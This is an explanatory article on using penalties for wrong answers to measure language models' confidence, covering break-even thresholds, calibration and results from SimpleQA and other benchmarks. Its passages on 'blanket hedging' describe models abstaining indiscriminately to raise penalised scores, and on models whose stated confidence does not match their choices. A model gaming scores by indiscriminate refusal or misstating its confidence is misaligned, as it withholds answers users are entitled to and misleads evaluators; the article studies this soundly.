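# Abstention Under Penalties for Wrong Answers as a Measure of Language Models' Confidence

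## The choice between answering and abstaining when errors cost points

A language model is a program that replies to written prompts using patterns learned from large amounts of text. Asked for a fact, it can answer or abstain, for example by replying "I don't know". When a wrong answer loses points and an abstention does not, the better choice depends on how likely the answer is to be right. The model's choices under such a rule are therefore evidence of how confident it acts, and researchers compare them with the confidence the model reports in words.

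Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Suppose this question appears on a test that awards 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A date picked blindly is right about once in 365 tries, so its expected score (the average over many such guesses) is roughly 0.003 points. "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is slightly better. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds for any test graded this way, because some answer always has at least a small chance of being right, while an abstention has none.

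If the examiner now deducts 1 point for a wrong date, the blind guess has an expected score of 1/365 − 364/365, or about −0.995, so abstaining, which scores 0, is better. A model with a 60% chance of producing the right date can expect 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. If the examiner raises the deduction to 3 points, the same answer has an expected score of 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, and the model should abstain even though its knowledge hasn't changed.

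### The break-even threshold

Write p for the probability that the answer is right and λ (lambda) for the penalty, the points a wrong answer loses when a right one earns 1 and an abstention earns 0. Answering gains 1 point with probability p and loses λ points with probability 1 − p, so its expected score is p − (1 − p)λ. Abstaining scores 0. The two choices are equally good when

p − (1 − p)λ = 0.

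Multiplying out gives p(1 + λ) = λ, so p = λ/(1 + λ). Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when p is above this break-even threshold, and a lower one when p is below it.

| Penalty λ | Break-even threshold | Expected score of answering at p = 60% | at p = 80% | at p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
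| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

High thresholds need very large penalties, and moving the threshold from 90% to 99% means raising λ from 9 to 99. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also show that the expected loss from a wrong choice is (1 + λ) times the distance between p and the threshold, so the choice matters little when p is close to the threshold. At a penalty of 9, answering with a 60% chance of being right loses 10 × 0.3 = 3 points on average. At a penalty of 3, answering with a 74% chance loses only 0.04 points on average.

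An examiner can also begin with the threshold, t, and set the penalty to match. Solving t = λ/(1 + λ) for λ gives λ = t/(1 − t), so a 90% threshold needs a penalty of 0.9/0.1 = 9. (*Why Language Models Hallucinate* prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold. This is a slip: the formula gives 3, and the same four researchers use 3 in their later paper.)

That later paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, mostly uses another version of the rule, in which errors cost nothing and abstaining earns partial credit. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) has a third version, with smaller numbers. For a threshold of 75% the three look like this:

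| Version of the rule | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Smaller numbers | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Credit for abstaining | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

Multiplying the first row by 1 − t, here 0.25, produces the second, and adding t to the second produces the third. Neither step changes which choice is best for any value of p. Both change the size of the scores, so average results under different versions need converting before they can be compared. The second version has the simplest arithmetic, since the expected score of answering is p − t. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* cautions that the rule supplies an incentive, but a model may still estimate its own p poorly. This caution applies to all three versions.

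The format comes from human examinations. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, describes the classic version, which deducts 1/(C − 1) points for a wrong answer on a question with C options. The break-even threshold is then 1/C, the success rate of a blind guess, so a candidate who can rule out even one option should answer. Some candidates leave such questions blank anyway, and De Laet (2016), in *Assessing engineering students with multiple choice exams*, reports that negative marking puts risk-averse students at a disadvantage.

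### Three readings of confidence

Researchers have three main ways to put a number on a model's confidence in an answer, and the numbers need not agree.

Stated confidence is the probability of being right that a model reports in words or numbers. Papers often call it verbal confidence. Wang and colleagues told each model the scoring rule and asked for an answer and a numeric confidence level. They then used a separate model to extract the decision and the number from the reply, and a fixed conversion to turn phrases into probabilities when a model had used words instead. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asked for the number in a second turn, after the model had committed to an answer.

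Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Log-probability confidence uses these probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read the probability of the chosen option's letter. For a longer answer, the researcher can multiply the probabilities of its tokens, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give about 0.68. This product can be low even when the model strongly favours one date, because the model may divide its probability between wordings such as "6 March" and "March 6th".

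Moon avoids the difficulty by asking two questions that each have only two possible replies. For P(True), Moon shows the model its own earlier answer in a fresh conversation and asks whether it is correct. For P(IK), short for "I know", the model judges whether it knows the answer before giving one. Both measures use the probability of the reply letter, averaged over both orders of the two options. These raw readings become probabilities of being right only after a researcher recalibrates them by comparing them with the model's record on questions with known answers and adjusting the scale to fit. Many companies also withhold log-probabilities for the models they sell, which Wang and colleagues give as a reason for relying on stated confidence.

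Revealed confidence is the range of confidence implied by the penalties at which a model answers and those at which it abstains. To measure it, the researcher asks the same question several times with different penalties. If the model answers at penalties of 1 and 3 and abstains at 9, it has acted as though its chance of being right lay between 75% and 90%. Three penalties can give only a range, and that range is a measure of confidence only if the model is choosing in order to score well.

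With many questions, a researcher can also estimate a model's implied threshold, the confidence level at which it answers half the time and abstains half the time. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates it from 1,000 four-option questions by fitting a curve that predicts the probability of abstaining from the model's confidence and the question's difficulty. Unlike revealed confidence, which applies to a single question, the implied threshold describes the model's general policy. Estimating it also requires a separate measure of confidence, because confidence is one of the curve's inputs.

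Suppose a model states 95% confidence in a date, its recalibrated P(True) is 70%, and it answers when a wrong answer loses 1 point but abstains when a wrong answer loses 3. These choices imply a confidence between 50% and 75%, which is consistent with the recalibrated P(True) but not with the stated 95%.

The choice is interesting as a measure of confidence because it affects the model's score. A stated confidence has no effect unless the examiner also scores it, so a model that attaches "95%" to a wrong answer otherwise does no worse than one that attaches "55%". Under a penalty of 9, a right answer scores 10 points more than a wrong one. People who say they are certain often become more careful when offered a bet, and an error penalty is meant to test models in a similar way.

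The comparison to a bet has limits. When researchers describe a penalty in the prompt of a model they are not training, the model has no points to lose, and a wrong answer does not change its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Such an experiment measures how the model acts on a penalty it has only read about, which depends on how well it understands the instruction as well as on its confidence. During training, by contrast, the score serves as a reward that changes the weights and makes replies that earned points more likely. Kalai and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper that examiners have traditionally applied error penalties only at the scoring stage, where the model cannot see them. Abstentions on such a test may still reflect doubt, but they cannot be a response to the size of the penalty.

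### Calibration, discrimination and coverage

Any reading of confidence can be good in one respect and useless in another, so the terms need keeping apart.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and 80 of them are right, it is calibrated at that level. Kalai and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast. The usual summary is expected calibration error, which groups answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence, of which 35 are right, and 50 at 60%, of which 30 are right. The first bin has a gap of 20 points and the second has none, so the expected calibration error is 10 points,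 or 0.10.

Discrimination is how well a confidence signal separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its numerical scale. A common measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

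A model might answer ten questions and get five right, assigning 99% confidence to each right answer and 95% to each wrong one. Its discrimination is perfect, since every right answer ranks above every wrong one. Its calibration is terrible, with an average confidence of 97% when only half its answers are right. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, a model acting on those figures would answer all ten questions, because every figure exceeds 90%, and score 5 − 45 = −40. But an examiner who accepted only answers with at least 97% confidence would keep the five right ones and record a score of 5. A second model that assigned 50% to all ten of its answers and also got five right would be perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination. Under the same penalty, it would abstain on every question and score 0.

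Moon trained OLMo 3, a small open model, to state better confidence. Two of the three training runs produced something close to the second model, with a reported confidence of 29% for nearly every answer. Averaged over the three runs, the bias in the stated figures fell by about 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the untrained model had claimed near-certainty almost everywhere. Judged by bias alone, the training would look successful, but the AUROC of the new figures was 0.29 below that of the internal signal they had been trained to match.

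Coverage is the share of questions a model answers instead of abstaining. A model that answers 40 questions out of 100 has a coverage of 40%. By itself this figure gives no hint of whether the model picked the right 40. Suppose that a model would get 60 of the 100 right if it answered them all, and that errors cost 3 points:

| What the model does | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Accuracy on answered questions | Total score |
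|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 100% | 60 | 40 | 60% | −60 |
| Answers the 40 it has most confidence in | 40% | 36 | 4 | 90% | 24 |
| Answers 40 picked at random | 40% | 24 | 16 | 60% | −24 |
| Abstains on everything | 0% | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

Under the version of the rule that gives credit for abstaining, Moon calculates a model's average gain over abstaining on every question as coverage × (accuracy on answered questions − t). For the second row of the table, this is 0.40 × (0.90 − 0.75) = 0.06 points per question, and for the third, 0.40 × (0.60 − 0.75) = −0.06. Dividing by 1 − t, or 0.25, converts these to 0.24 and −0.24 points per question, which are the table's totals divided by its 100 questions. A model gains from answering only if its accuracy on the questions it answers is above the threshold t.

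The third row shows blanket hedging, in which the model abstains at a rate that has little to do with whether it would have been right. It still scores 36 points more than answering everything, because answers lose points on average here and it gives fewer of them. The abstention rate alone can't distinguish it from the model that chose well, since the rate is 60% in both middle rows.

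## What an answer or an abstention reveals about a model's confidence

A single choice only bounds a model's confidence. If a model loses 3 points for a wrong answer and chooses whatever gives it the highest expected score, it will answer only when it puts its chance of being right at 75% or more. An answer therefore shows that its confidence is somewhere between 75% and 100%. An abstention shows that its confidence is at most 75%, but it could be just under that or far lower.

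Asking the question again with other penalties narrows the range for a model's confidence. If the model answers at penalties of 1 and 3 but abstains at 9, the range is 75–90%. The examiner can then try a penalty of 5, where the break-even threshold is 5/6, or about 83%. The range narrows to 83–90% if the model answers and to 75–83% if it abstains.

Now suppose the model also states that it is 95% confident. At 95%, answering under a penalty of 9 would earn half a point on average, which the model gives up by abstaining. A model acting on 95% confidence would keep answering until the penalty passed 19. The stated figure is only 5 percentage points above the top of the bracket, but the model states a 5% chance of being wrong and acts as though the chance were at least 10%, which is at least twice as high.

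This reading assumes that the model is risk-neutral, meaning that it chooses whichever option gives the higher average score, and that its confidence stays the same from one penalty to the next. No single level of confidence fits a model that answers at a penalty of 1, abstains at 3 and answers again at 9. Some of this inconsistency may be noise, since models usually choose their words partly at random, so the examiner should repeat the question several times at each penalty, each time in a new conversation. Asking people about their beliefs can change what they do next, and *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with language models by asking for beliefs and decisions in separate conversations.

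An examiner can also get a bracket from one reply. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which compares marking schemes on 31 language models, includes confidence-based marking, where the model attaches a level of 1, 2 or 3 to its answer:

| Level chosen | Right answer | Wrong answer | Expected score if the chance of being right is p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | p |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 4p − 2 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | 9p − 6 |

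Level 2 is better than level 1 when p exceeds 67%, and level 3 is better than level 2 when p exceeds 80%. A risk-neutral model that picks level 2 therefore has a confidence between 67% and 80%. The scheme cannot distinguish a confidence of 60% from one of 30%, because level 1 is the best choice for both.

### Average and marginal accuracy

Looking only at how often a model is right when it answers, without the series of penalties, can be misleading. A model that gets 82% of its answers right under a penalty of 1 may seem to respect the 50% threshold by a wide margin even if it doesn't.

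But suppose the model answered 100 questions, 80 of them with a 95% chance of being right and 20 with a 30% chance. It gets 76 right from the larger group and 6 from the smaller one, or 82 in total. The 20 weak answers earn 6 points and lose 14, so the model scores 64 when it would have scored 72 by withholding them. Its average accuracy is well above the threshold, even though it should have withheld a fifth of its answers. To learn how confident the model must be before it answers, the examiner needs its marginal accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the questions it only just decided to answer.

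Researchers who study discrimination call this the problem of infra-marginality. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, imagine police officers who search any driver with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance, and black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. The officers apply the same threshold to everyone, but they find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and only 50% of their searches of black drivers. Anyone comparing these rates would wrongly conclude that the officers had demanded stronger evidence before searching white drivers. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) gives a lending example in which a single threshold of 50% leads to repayment rates of 71% in one group and 64% in another.

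Two language models with the same threshold can differ in accuracy because their confidence is spread differently across questions. A model that usually either is certain or has no idea will be right on nearly all the questions it answers, while one that is 60% sure on many questions will make more mistakes.

Coverage and accuracy together still don't determine a model's threshold. Simoiu and colleagues construct a group of drivers whom officers search 64% of the time, finding contraband in 44% of searches. Those figures can arise from a search threshold of 35%, or from one of 25% if the drivers' chances of carrying contraband are more spread out. Likewise, two models could have the same coverage and accuracy but thresholds 10 points apart.

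Testing a model at several penalties avoids this problem by identifying the questions it stops answering as the penalty rises. If a model answers some questions at a penalty of 1 but declines them at a penalty of 3, its revealed confidence on them is between 50% and 75%. The examiner already has its answers from the run with the lower penalty. If the model estimates its chances well and acts on those estimates, between 50% and 75% of these answers should be right. If only 30% are right, the model is answering too readily, even if its overall average is good.

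### Why stated confidence and choices can disagree

Whether a model abstains can depend on its preferences as well as its confidence, so the model that states 95% and abstains at a penalty of 9 may not have a real confidence of 75–90%. Yamin and colleagues give the example of a medical agent that doesn't ask a patient follow-up questions. The agent may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may be treating extra questions as a burden on the patient, and its behaviour would look the same in either case.

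To learn what people believe, economists often pay them according to a proper scoring rule, under which people do best on average by reporting their real beliefs. One such rule charges a person the squared difference between their stated probability c and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If their real belief is p, the expected charge is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which is lowest when c = p. This works if people prefer more money to less. Yamin and colleagues consider it hard to justify assuming any particular preference of this kind for a language model, and hard to give a model a credible incentive in a simulation. They instead test whether a model's reports and choices could both come from some roughly rational agent, whatever its preferences. They describe passing the test as closer to "failing to falsify" the report than to proving it.

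At least five things could explain a mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its choices to answer or abstain: risk aversion, a misread payoff, faulty arithmetic, a habit of answering, and a stated confidence that is wrong.

A risk-averse model might be 95% confident and still abstain because it gives losses extra weight. If it treats each lost point as k lost points, the threshold rises from λ/(1 + λ) to kλ/(1 + kλ). With k = 3, the thresholds at penalties of 1, 3 and 9 become 75%, 90% and about 96%. Answering at a penalty of 3 and abstaining at 9 then implies a confidence between 90% and 96%, which is consistent with the stated 95%. Any bracket computed without knowing k may be too low.

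Exam takers with equal confidence can make different choices about whether to answer, and attitudes to risk are probably only part of the reason. In economists' models, described in an article on VoxEU, each student has a personal threshold for answering, and more risk-averse students have a higher one. Baldiga (2014), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, found that everyone answered every question when wrong answers had no penalty. When wrong answers lost points, women answered significantly fewer questions than men, although the two groups didn't differ in knowledge of the material or in confidence. Differences in risk preferences accounted for less than half of the gap. In a field experiment by the economist Nagore Iriberri, however, risk aversion was the main factor in a similar gap, ahead of confidence.

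Test designers disagree about how much risk aversion matters for exams. In *Analyzing Test-Taking Behavior*, Budescu and Bo (2015) conclude from a model of examinees that any penalty punishes them too heavily, especially those who are risk-averse. The simulations in *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests* also show a disadvantage for risk-averse candidates, but it is small compared with the measurement error that penalties prevent. An examiner measuring knowledge can accept that trade-off, but it is less attractive to a researcher measuring confidence, because risk aversion shifts the confidence estimate itself.

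The most direct way to detect risk aversion is to offer the model a bet with known odds. Suppose a box holds 95 winning balls and 5 losing ones, and a draw wins 1 point or loses 9. A risk-averse model with k = 3 should decline this bet, just as it declines the question, whereas a risk-neutral model that only overstated its confidence on the question should accept. Another way is to remove the losses by rewarding omissions instead of penalising errors. *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules* shows that the two methods lead to the same choices only under risk neutrality, and attributes the differences in students' behaviour in its field experiment to risk aversion.

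The model may also have misread the scoring rule, for example by assuming that abstaining loses points too. The examiner can check by asking how many points a wrong answer loses. A harder question is how certain the model would need to be before answering, which participants indicated in three experiments in *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests*. Under a penalty of 9, the threshold that maximises expected score is 90%. A model that gives 50% has misunderstood the rule or miscalculated, while one that gives 97% may be expressing caution.

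Faulty arithmetic can look very much like caution. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, print two sample outputs in which the confidence is 95% and a wrong answer costs 8 points. One calculates 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−8) = 0.55 and concludes that the model should answer. The other contains no calculation. It argues that the possible loss outweighs the possible gain even at high confidence. The reasoning could reflect an aversion to losses or a failure to multiply by the probabilities. To find out, the examiner can supply the probability and the payoffs and ask for the expected score. A model that correctly gets 0.55 and still abstains is being cautious. (Much older models struggled with this step in general. Tang and Kejriwal (2022), in *Can Language Representation Models Think in Bets?*, found that models of the BERT generation chose well between bets only after training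 on bets with the same structure.)

A habit of answering produces the opposite mismatch. For example, a model gives its confidence as 60% but still answers when the penalty is 9, although the expected score for answering is −3. It may interpret the rule correctly and still answer because it was trained to respond to questions with answers. Wang and colleagues suspect a habit of this sort, because telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

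Finally, the model's choice may be sensible and its stated number wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's decisions may track its real confidence better than its words do. To test this, the examiner collects the questions on which the model stated 95%, answered at a penalty of 3 and abstained at 9, and then marks the answers it gave at 3. If about 82% are right, the choices were good and the stated figure was too high. If about 95% are right, the stated figure was accurate and the model should have kept answering. Accuracy can't show which number the model was acting on, though, because a model that was sincerely but mistakenly 95% confident might still abstain at the right time out of risk aversion. The bet with known odds can detect this case too.

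The tests work best in combination, because each explanation predicts a different set of results if it is the only thing wrong:

| Explanation | States the cost of an error correctly | Computes expected scores correctly from given numbers | Chooses well on bets with known odds | Stated confidence matches accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion | Yes | Yes | No, declines some good bets | Yes |
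| Misread payoff | No | Yes | No, if the bet words the payoff the same way | Yes |
| Faulty arithmetic | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Habit of answering | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong stated number | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A model with a habit of answering passes all four tests, but its abstentions on real questions hardly change with the penalty, which reveals the habit. Real models may have several of these faults at once.

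### Payoffs that no level of confidence can explain

Under some payoffs, one of the two choices, answering or abstaining, is at least as good as the other whatever the model believes. The model's choice then reveals nothing about its confidence, but these payoffs are good tests of whether the model is trying to score well.

On a question with four options, the most likely option always has at least a 25% chance of being right, so a model maximising its expected score has no reason to abstain when the penalty is below 1/3. *To Guess or Not to Guess* makes the same point about the classic exam formula, under which the expected score for answering is always at least as high as for leaving a blank. *Check The Scoreboard* applied that formula to language models and found that GPT-5 models rarely abstained, while Command-R+, a weaker open model, often did. Doubt alone can't explain Command-R+'s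 abstentions, because even a model with no idea of the answer would lose nothing on average by guessing.

Wu and colleagues also tried the opposite extreme, where a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point. Under this rule, answering can never have a higher expected score than abstaining, and the two are equal only if the model is certain of its answer. Yet on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the models abstained only 6–42% of the time. Risk aversion would have made them abstain more, so it can't explain these low rates.

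The researchers then replaced the science questions with a pure gamble on four boxes, keeping the same payoffs. They worded the gamble in 100 different ways, and the models declined it 93–99% of the time. The models could evidently work out from the payoffs that playing was pointless. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary skills but fail to combine them when they also have a question to answer.

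To test this, they split the task into three separate calls: one to answer the question, one to estimate confidence, and one to decide whether to submit the answer. At a penalty of 8, the average GPQA score across six models rose from −3.47 to −1.31 points per question. Listing the three steps in a single prompt barely improved the score. The quality of the confidence estimate also mattered. When the confidence call included only the chosen letter, without the reasoning behind it, calibration improved, and so did the final score in 10 of 12 comparisons.

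These results make it unlikely that the models, which date from 2024, are generally unable to read payoffs, though newer or older models may differ. The results are less useful for telling whether the models fail to combine skills or have a habit of answering. Splitting the task would help in either case, because the call that makes the decision no longer has to answer the question.

### What an examiner can't learn from the score

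An improved score under a penalty doesn't show that a model has learned which of its answers are wrong. Suppose the model facing the earlier 100 questions, 60 of which it would get right, now abstains on 40 instead of 60. The penalty is still 3:

| What the model does | Right | Wrong | Score | Declined questions it would have got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60 | 40 | −60 | None declined |
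| Abstains on 40 at random | 36 | 24 | −36 | 24 of 40 |
| Abstains on 40 that are mostly errors | 52 | 8 | 28 | 8 of 40 |
| Abstains on everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 of 100 |

Blanket hedging again scores higher than answering everything, by 24 points for the model that abstains on 40 questions at random and by 60 for the one that abstains on all of them. The model that recognises most of its errors gains 88 points, but skipping 40 questions at random would gain 24 of those, so only 64 come from choosing which questions to skip.

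A model can also score 0 despite having some ability to tell which questions it would get right. If a model abstains on 40 questions and would have got r of them right, its score is 60 − 4r. With r = 15, the score is 0, the same as for a model that abstains on everything. Yet this model is right on 75% of the questions it answers and would have been right on only 37.5% of those it declined.

Splitting the task greatly improved the average score on GPQA, to −1.31, but a model that refused every question would have scored 0. GPT-4o did much better than the average. It went from −3.34 when it answered without being told about the risk to −0.05 with separate calls, which is still slightly worse than refusing every question.

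Random abstention multiplies the score for answering everything by the coverage, so on average it produces a score between 0 and that score. GPT-4o's −0.05 is in this range, so the model could have gotten it by abstaining at random on nearly every question. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, the same model went from 0.15 to 0.48 at the same penalty. Random abstention can't be expected to raise a positive score, so the model must have abstained mainly on questions it would have answered wrongly.

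When the penalty for a wrong answer was a quarter of the reward for a right one, splitting the task lowered the six-model average on GPQA from 0.35 to 0.30. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to models abstaining when guessing had a positive expected score, and they recommend removing the option to abstain in such cases. If splitting the task raises a model's score at high penalties but lowers it at low ones, the model may have become more reluctant to answer in general.

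### Making the model answer what it declined

The most informative way to distinguish random abstention from abstention on likely errors is to require the model to answer the questions it declined. In the 100-question example, the model that abstained at random gets 60% of its declined questions right, the same as on those it answered. The model that abstained on most of the questions it would have got wrong gets 20% of its declined questions right, compared with 87% of those it answered.

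*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) defines the counterfactual score as the score a system would have had if it could not abstain. In the paper's example, a customer is choosing between two image-recognition services. Each has a free version that sometimes abstains and a paid version that never does, and the customer wants to predict how good the paid version is from the free one. The customer can estimate the missing results statistically if every image has some chance of getting a prediction and the test images are independent of the training data. If a service always abstains on the same images, the customer can't estimate those results, because the hidden predictions could be arbitrarily bad.

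When a language model abstains, the examiner can usually ask again for an answer. Yamin and colleagues let models defer a diagnosis and then asked what they would decide if they had to. The new request changes the prompt, so a forced answer may differ from the one the model would have given the first time. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate calls to ask for the answer first and then offer the chance to withdraw it.

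Comparing the accuracy of a model's forced answers with that of its voluntary answers shows whether it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Comparing the accuracy of the forced answers with the break-even threshold shows whether abstaining improved its score. The model that abstained on everything would have got 60% right, which is below the 75% threshold, so it scored better by abstaining on every question than it would have by answering them all. If it had a 60% chance of being right on each question and no way to distinguish between them, abstaining on all of them was the best it could do.

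A single combined score can blur this distinction. Choe and colleagues describe a measure by Condessa and colleagues that credits a system for each right answer it gives and each wrong answer it withholds. In the 100-question example, the model that recognises most of its errors earns 52 + 32 = 84 credits, and the one that abstains at random earns 36 + 16 = 52. But answering everything earns 60 credits and abstaining on everything earns 40, the reverse of their order under a penalty of 3. This happens because the credits equal the score under a penalty of 1, plus the number of wrong answers the model would give if it answered everything, which is constant. The measure therefore has a built-in threshold of 50%. A model earns less credit on average by withholding an answer that has a 60% chance of being right, even though withholding is the better choice when a wrong answer loses 3 points.

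The averaging problem also affects the forced answers. If 8 of 40 declined answers are right, the model may have had roughly a 20% chance on each. Or it may have been almost sure to get 8 right and had no chance on the other 32, in which case it should have answered those 8. Repeating the questions at lower penalties can help tell these cases apart, because a model that knew it would almost certainly get those 8 right would start answering them as the penalty fell and keep abstaining on the rest.

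## Observed behaviour on benchmarks that deduct points for errors

Most published scores for language models come from tests that deduct nothing for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues (2025) checked ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine mark each response right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies on a scale of 1 to 10, but under its rubric an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair reply that contains false statements.

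Kalai and colleagues think hallucinations (plausible false statements) survive the later stages of training partly because many benchmarks don't deduct points for errors. On these benchmarks, a model that guesses when unsure outscores an otherwise identical one that abstains, so a developer who chooses between them by score will release the one that guesses. They argue that adding a test for hallucinations won't help much, because developers will weigh its result against many others that favour guessing.

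Kalai and colleagues propose changing the mainstream tests instead. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence is above a stated target. The instruction would also give the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know", set so that answering and abstaining have the same expected score when confidence equals the target. A target of 0 is ordinary grading, and the instruction could then ask for a best guess. Error penalties were already common in research on hallucination, but researchers had rarely told the model what the penalty was. Kalai and colleagues name Wu and colleagues' experiments as a notable exception.

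If a benchmark doesn't tell models the penalty for a wrong answer, no model can be best at every penalty, because a cautious model does better when the penalty is heavy and a bold one does better when it is light. If the instructions state the penalty, a single model can be best at every penalty. The stated penalty doesn't have to match the harm an error would do in a real application. Kalai and colleagues would accept a somewhat arbitrary or even random one, provided that it is in the instructions.

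Kalai and colleagues call the ideal response to such instructions behavioural calibration, which means answering exactly those questions on which the model's chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. An examiner can test for it by running the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the numbers of right and wrong answers, without asking the model to put a number on its confidence. However, a model can be behaviourally calibrated without being good at telling which questions it will get right. For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right on every question is behaviourally calibrated if it answers everything at a threshold of 50% and nothing at 75%. Kalai and colleagues left open whether existing models are behaviourally calibrated.

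### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is OpenAI's test of short factual questions, and its graders sort replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. In a post that accompanied the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues compared the results of o4-mini with those of gpt-5-thinking-mini, a newer and smaller member of the GPT-5 family. The last three columns below rescore OpenAI's percentages, in points per 100 questions:

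| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at λ = 0 | at λ = 1 | at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| Abstaining on everything | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, o4-mini scores 2 points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it scores 47 points lower, and with a penalty of 3, it scores 145 points lower. Because o4-mini gave 2 more right answers but 49 more wrong ones, any penalty above 2/49 of a point, or about 0.04, puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

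At a penalty of 1, both models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. When they answered, gpt-5-thinking-mini was right 46% of the time and o4-mini 24%. Because these averages are below the 50% threshold, each model must have answered some questions on which it had less than an even chance of being right. An average above the threshold would not rule out such answers, as the previous section explained. Answering those questions was not necessarily a mistake, because the table applies penalties to answers the models had already given, and either model might have abstained more often if it had been told about the penalties beforehand.

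The percentages also don't show how well gpt-5-thinking-mini's abstentions pick out the questions it would get wrong. If it would have got 24% right by answering everything, as o4-mini nearly did, then only 2 of the 52 answers it withheld per 100 questions would have been right, and its abstentions were very well chosen. If it would have got 46% right, its abstentions were no better than random. The second possibility seems unlikely, since the model would have to answer almost twice as many questions correctly as o4-mini, but the true figure could fall anywhere in the wide range between the two. Finding it would require making the model answer the questions it declined.

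Some older OpenAI models show a similar difference in willingness to abstain. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that o1-mini and o1-preview, which spend longer reasoning before they reply, declined questions more often than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o. OpenAI suggests that reasoning may help a model notice when it doesn't know the answer. But o4-mini, which also reasons before it replies, declined only 1% of questions, so reasoning alone isn't enough to make a model abstain often.

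### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs independent comparisons of AI models, deducts points for wrong answers in one of its main benchmarks. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system using OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were too easy or ambiguous. Models must answer from memory, without a search engine or other tools.

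Every question has a short, exact answer. One asks for the higher heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the question counts as not attempted. A second language model grades the replies.

The score, originally called the Omniscience Index and now the Net Score, is

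100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1, which puts the break-even threshold at 50%. Partially correct answers and abstentions both score 0. The scale runs from −100 to 100.

Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, which they define as

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to get right, including those it declined to answer. If a model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 5 wrong, only 5% of its answers are false, but its hallucination rate is 100% because it never abstained. A model that declines every question has a rate of 0%.

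Models learn from the prompt that errors are worse than abstentions, but not how much worse. The instructions ask for just the answer. A model that doesn't know it, or needs more context or tools, should be clear about this because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". That is compatible with any penalty above zero. A model that answers whenever it has a 20% chance of being right is following a sensible policy for a penalty of 0.25, and it has no way of knowing that the real penalty is 1. (The paper summarises the prompt as telling models to answer only if they are confident, which is a stronger instruction than the one it prints.)

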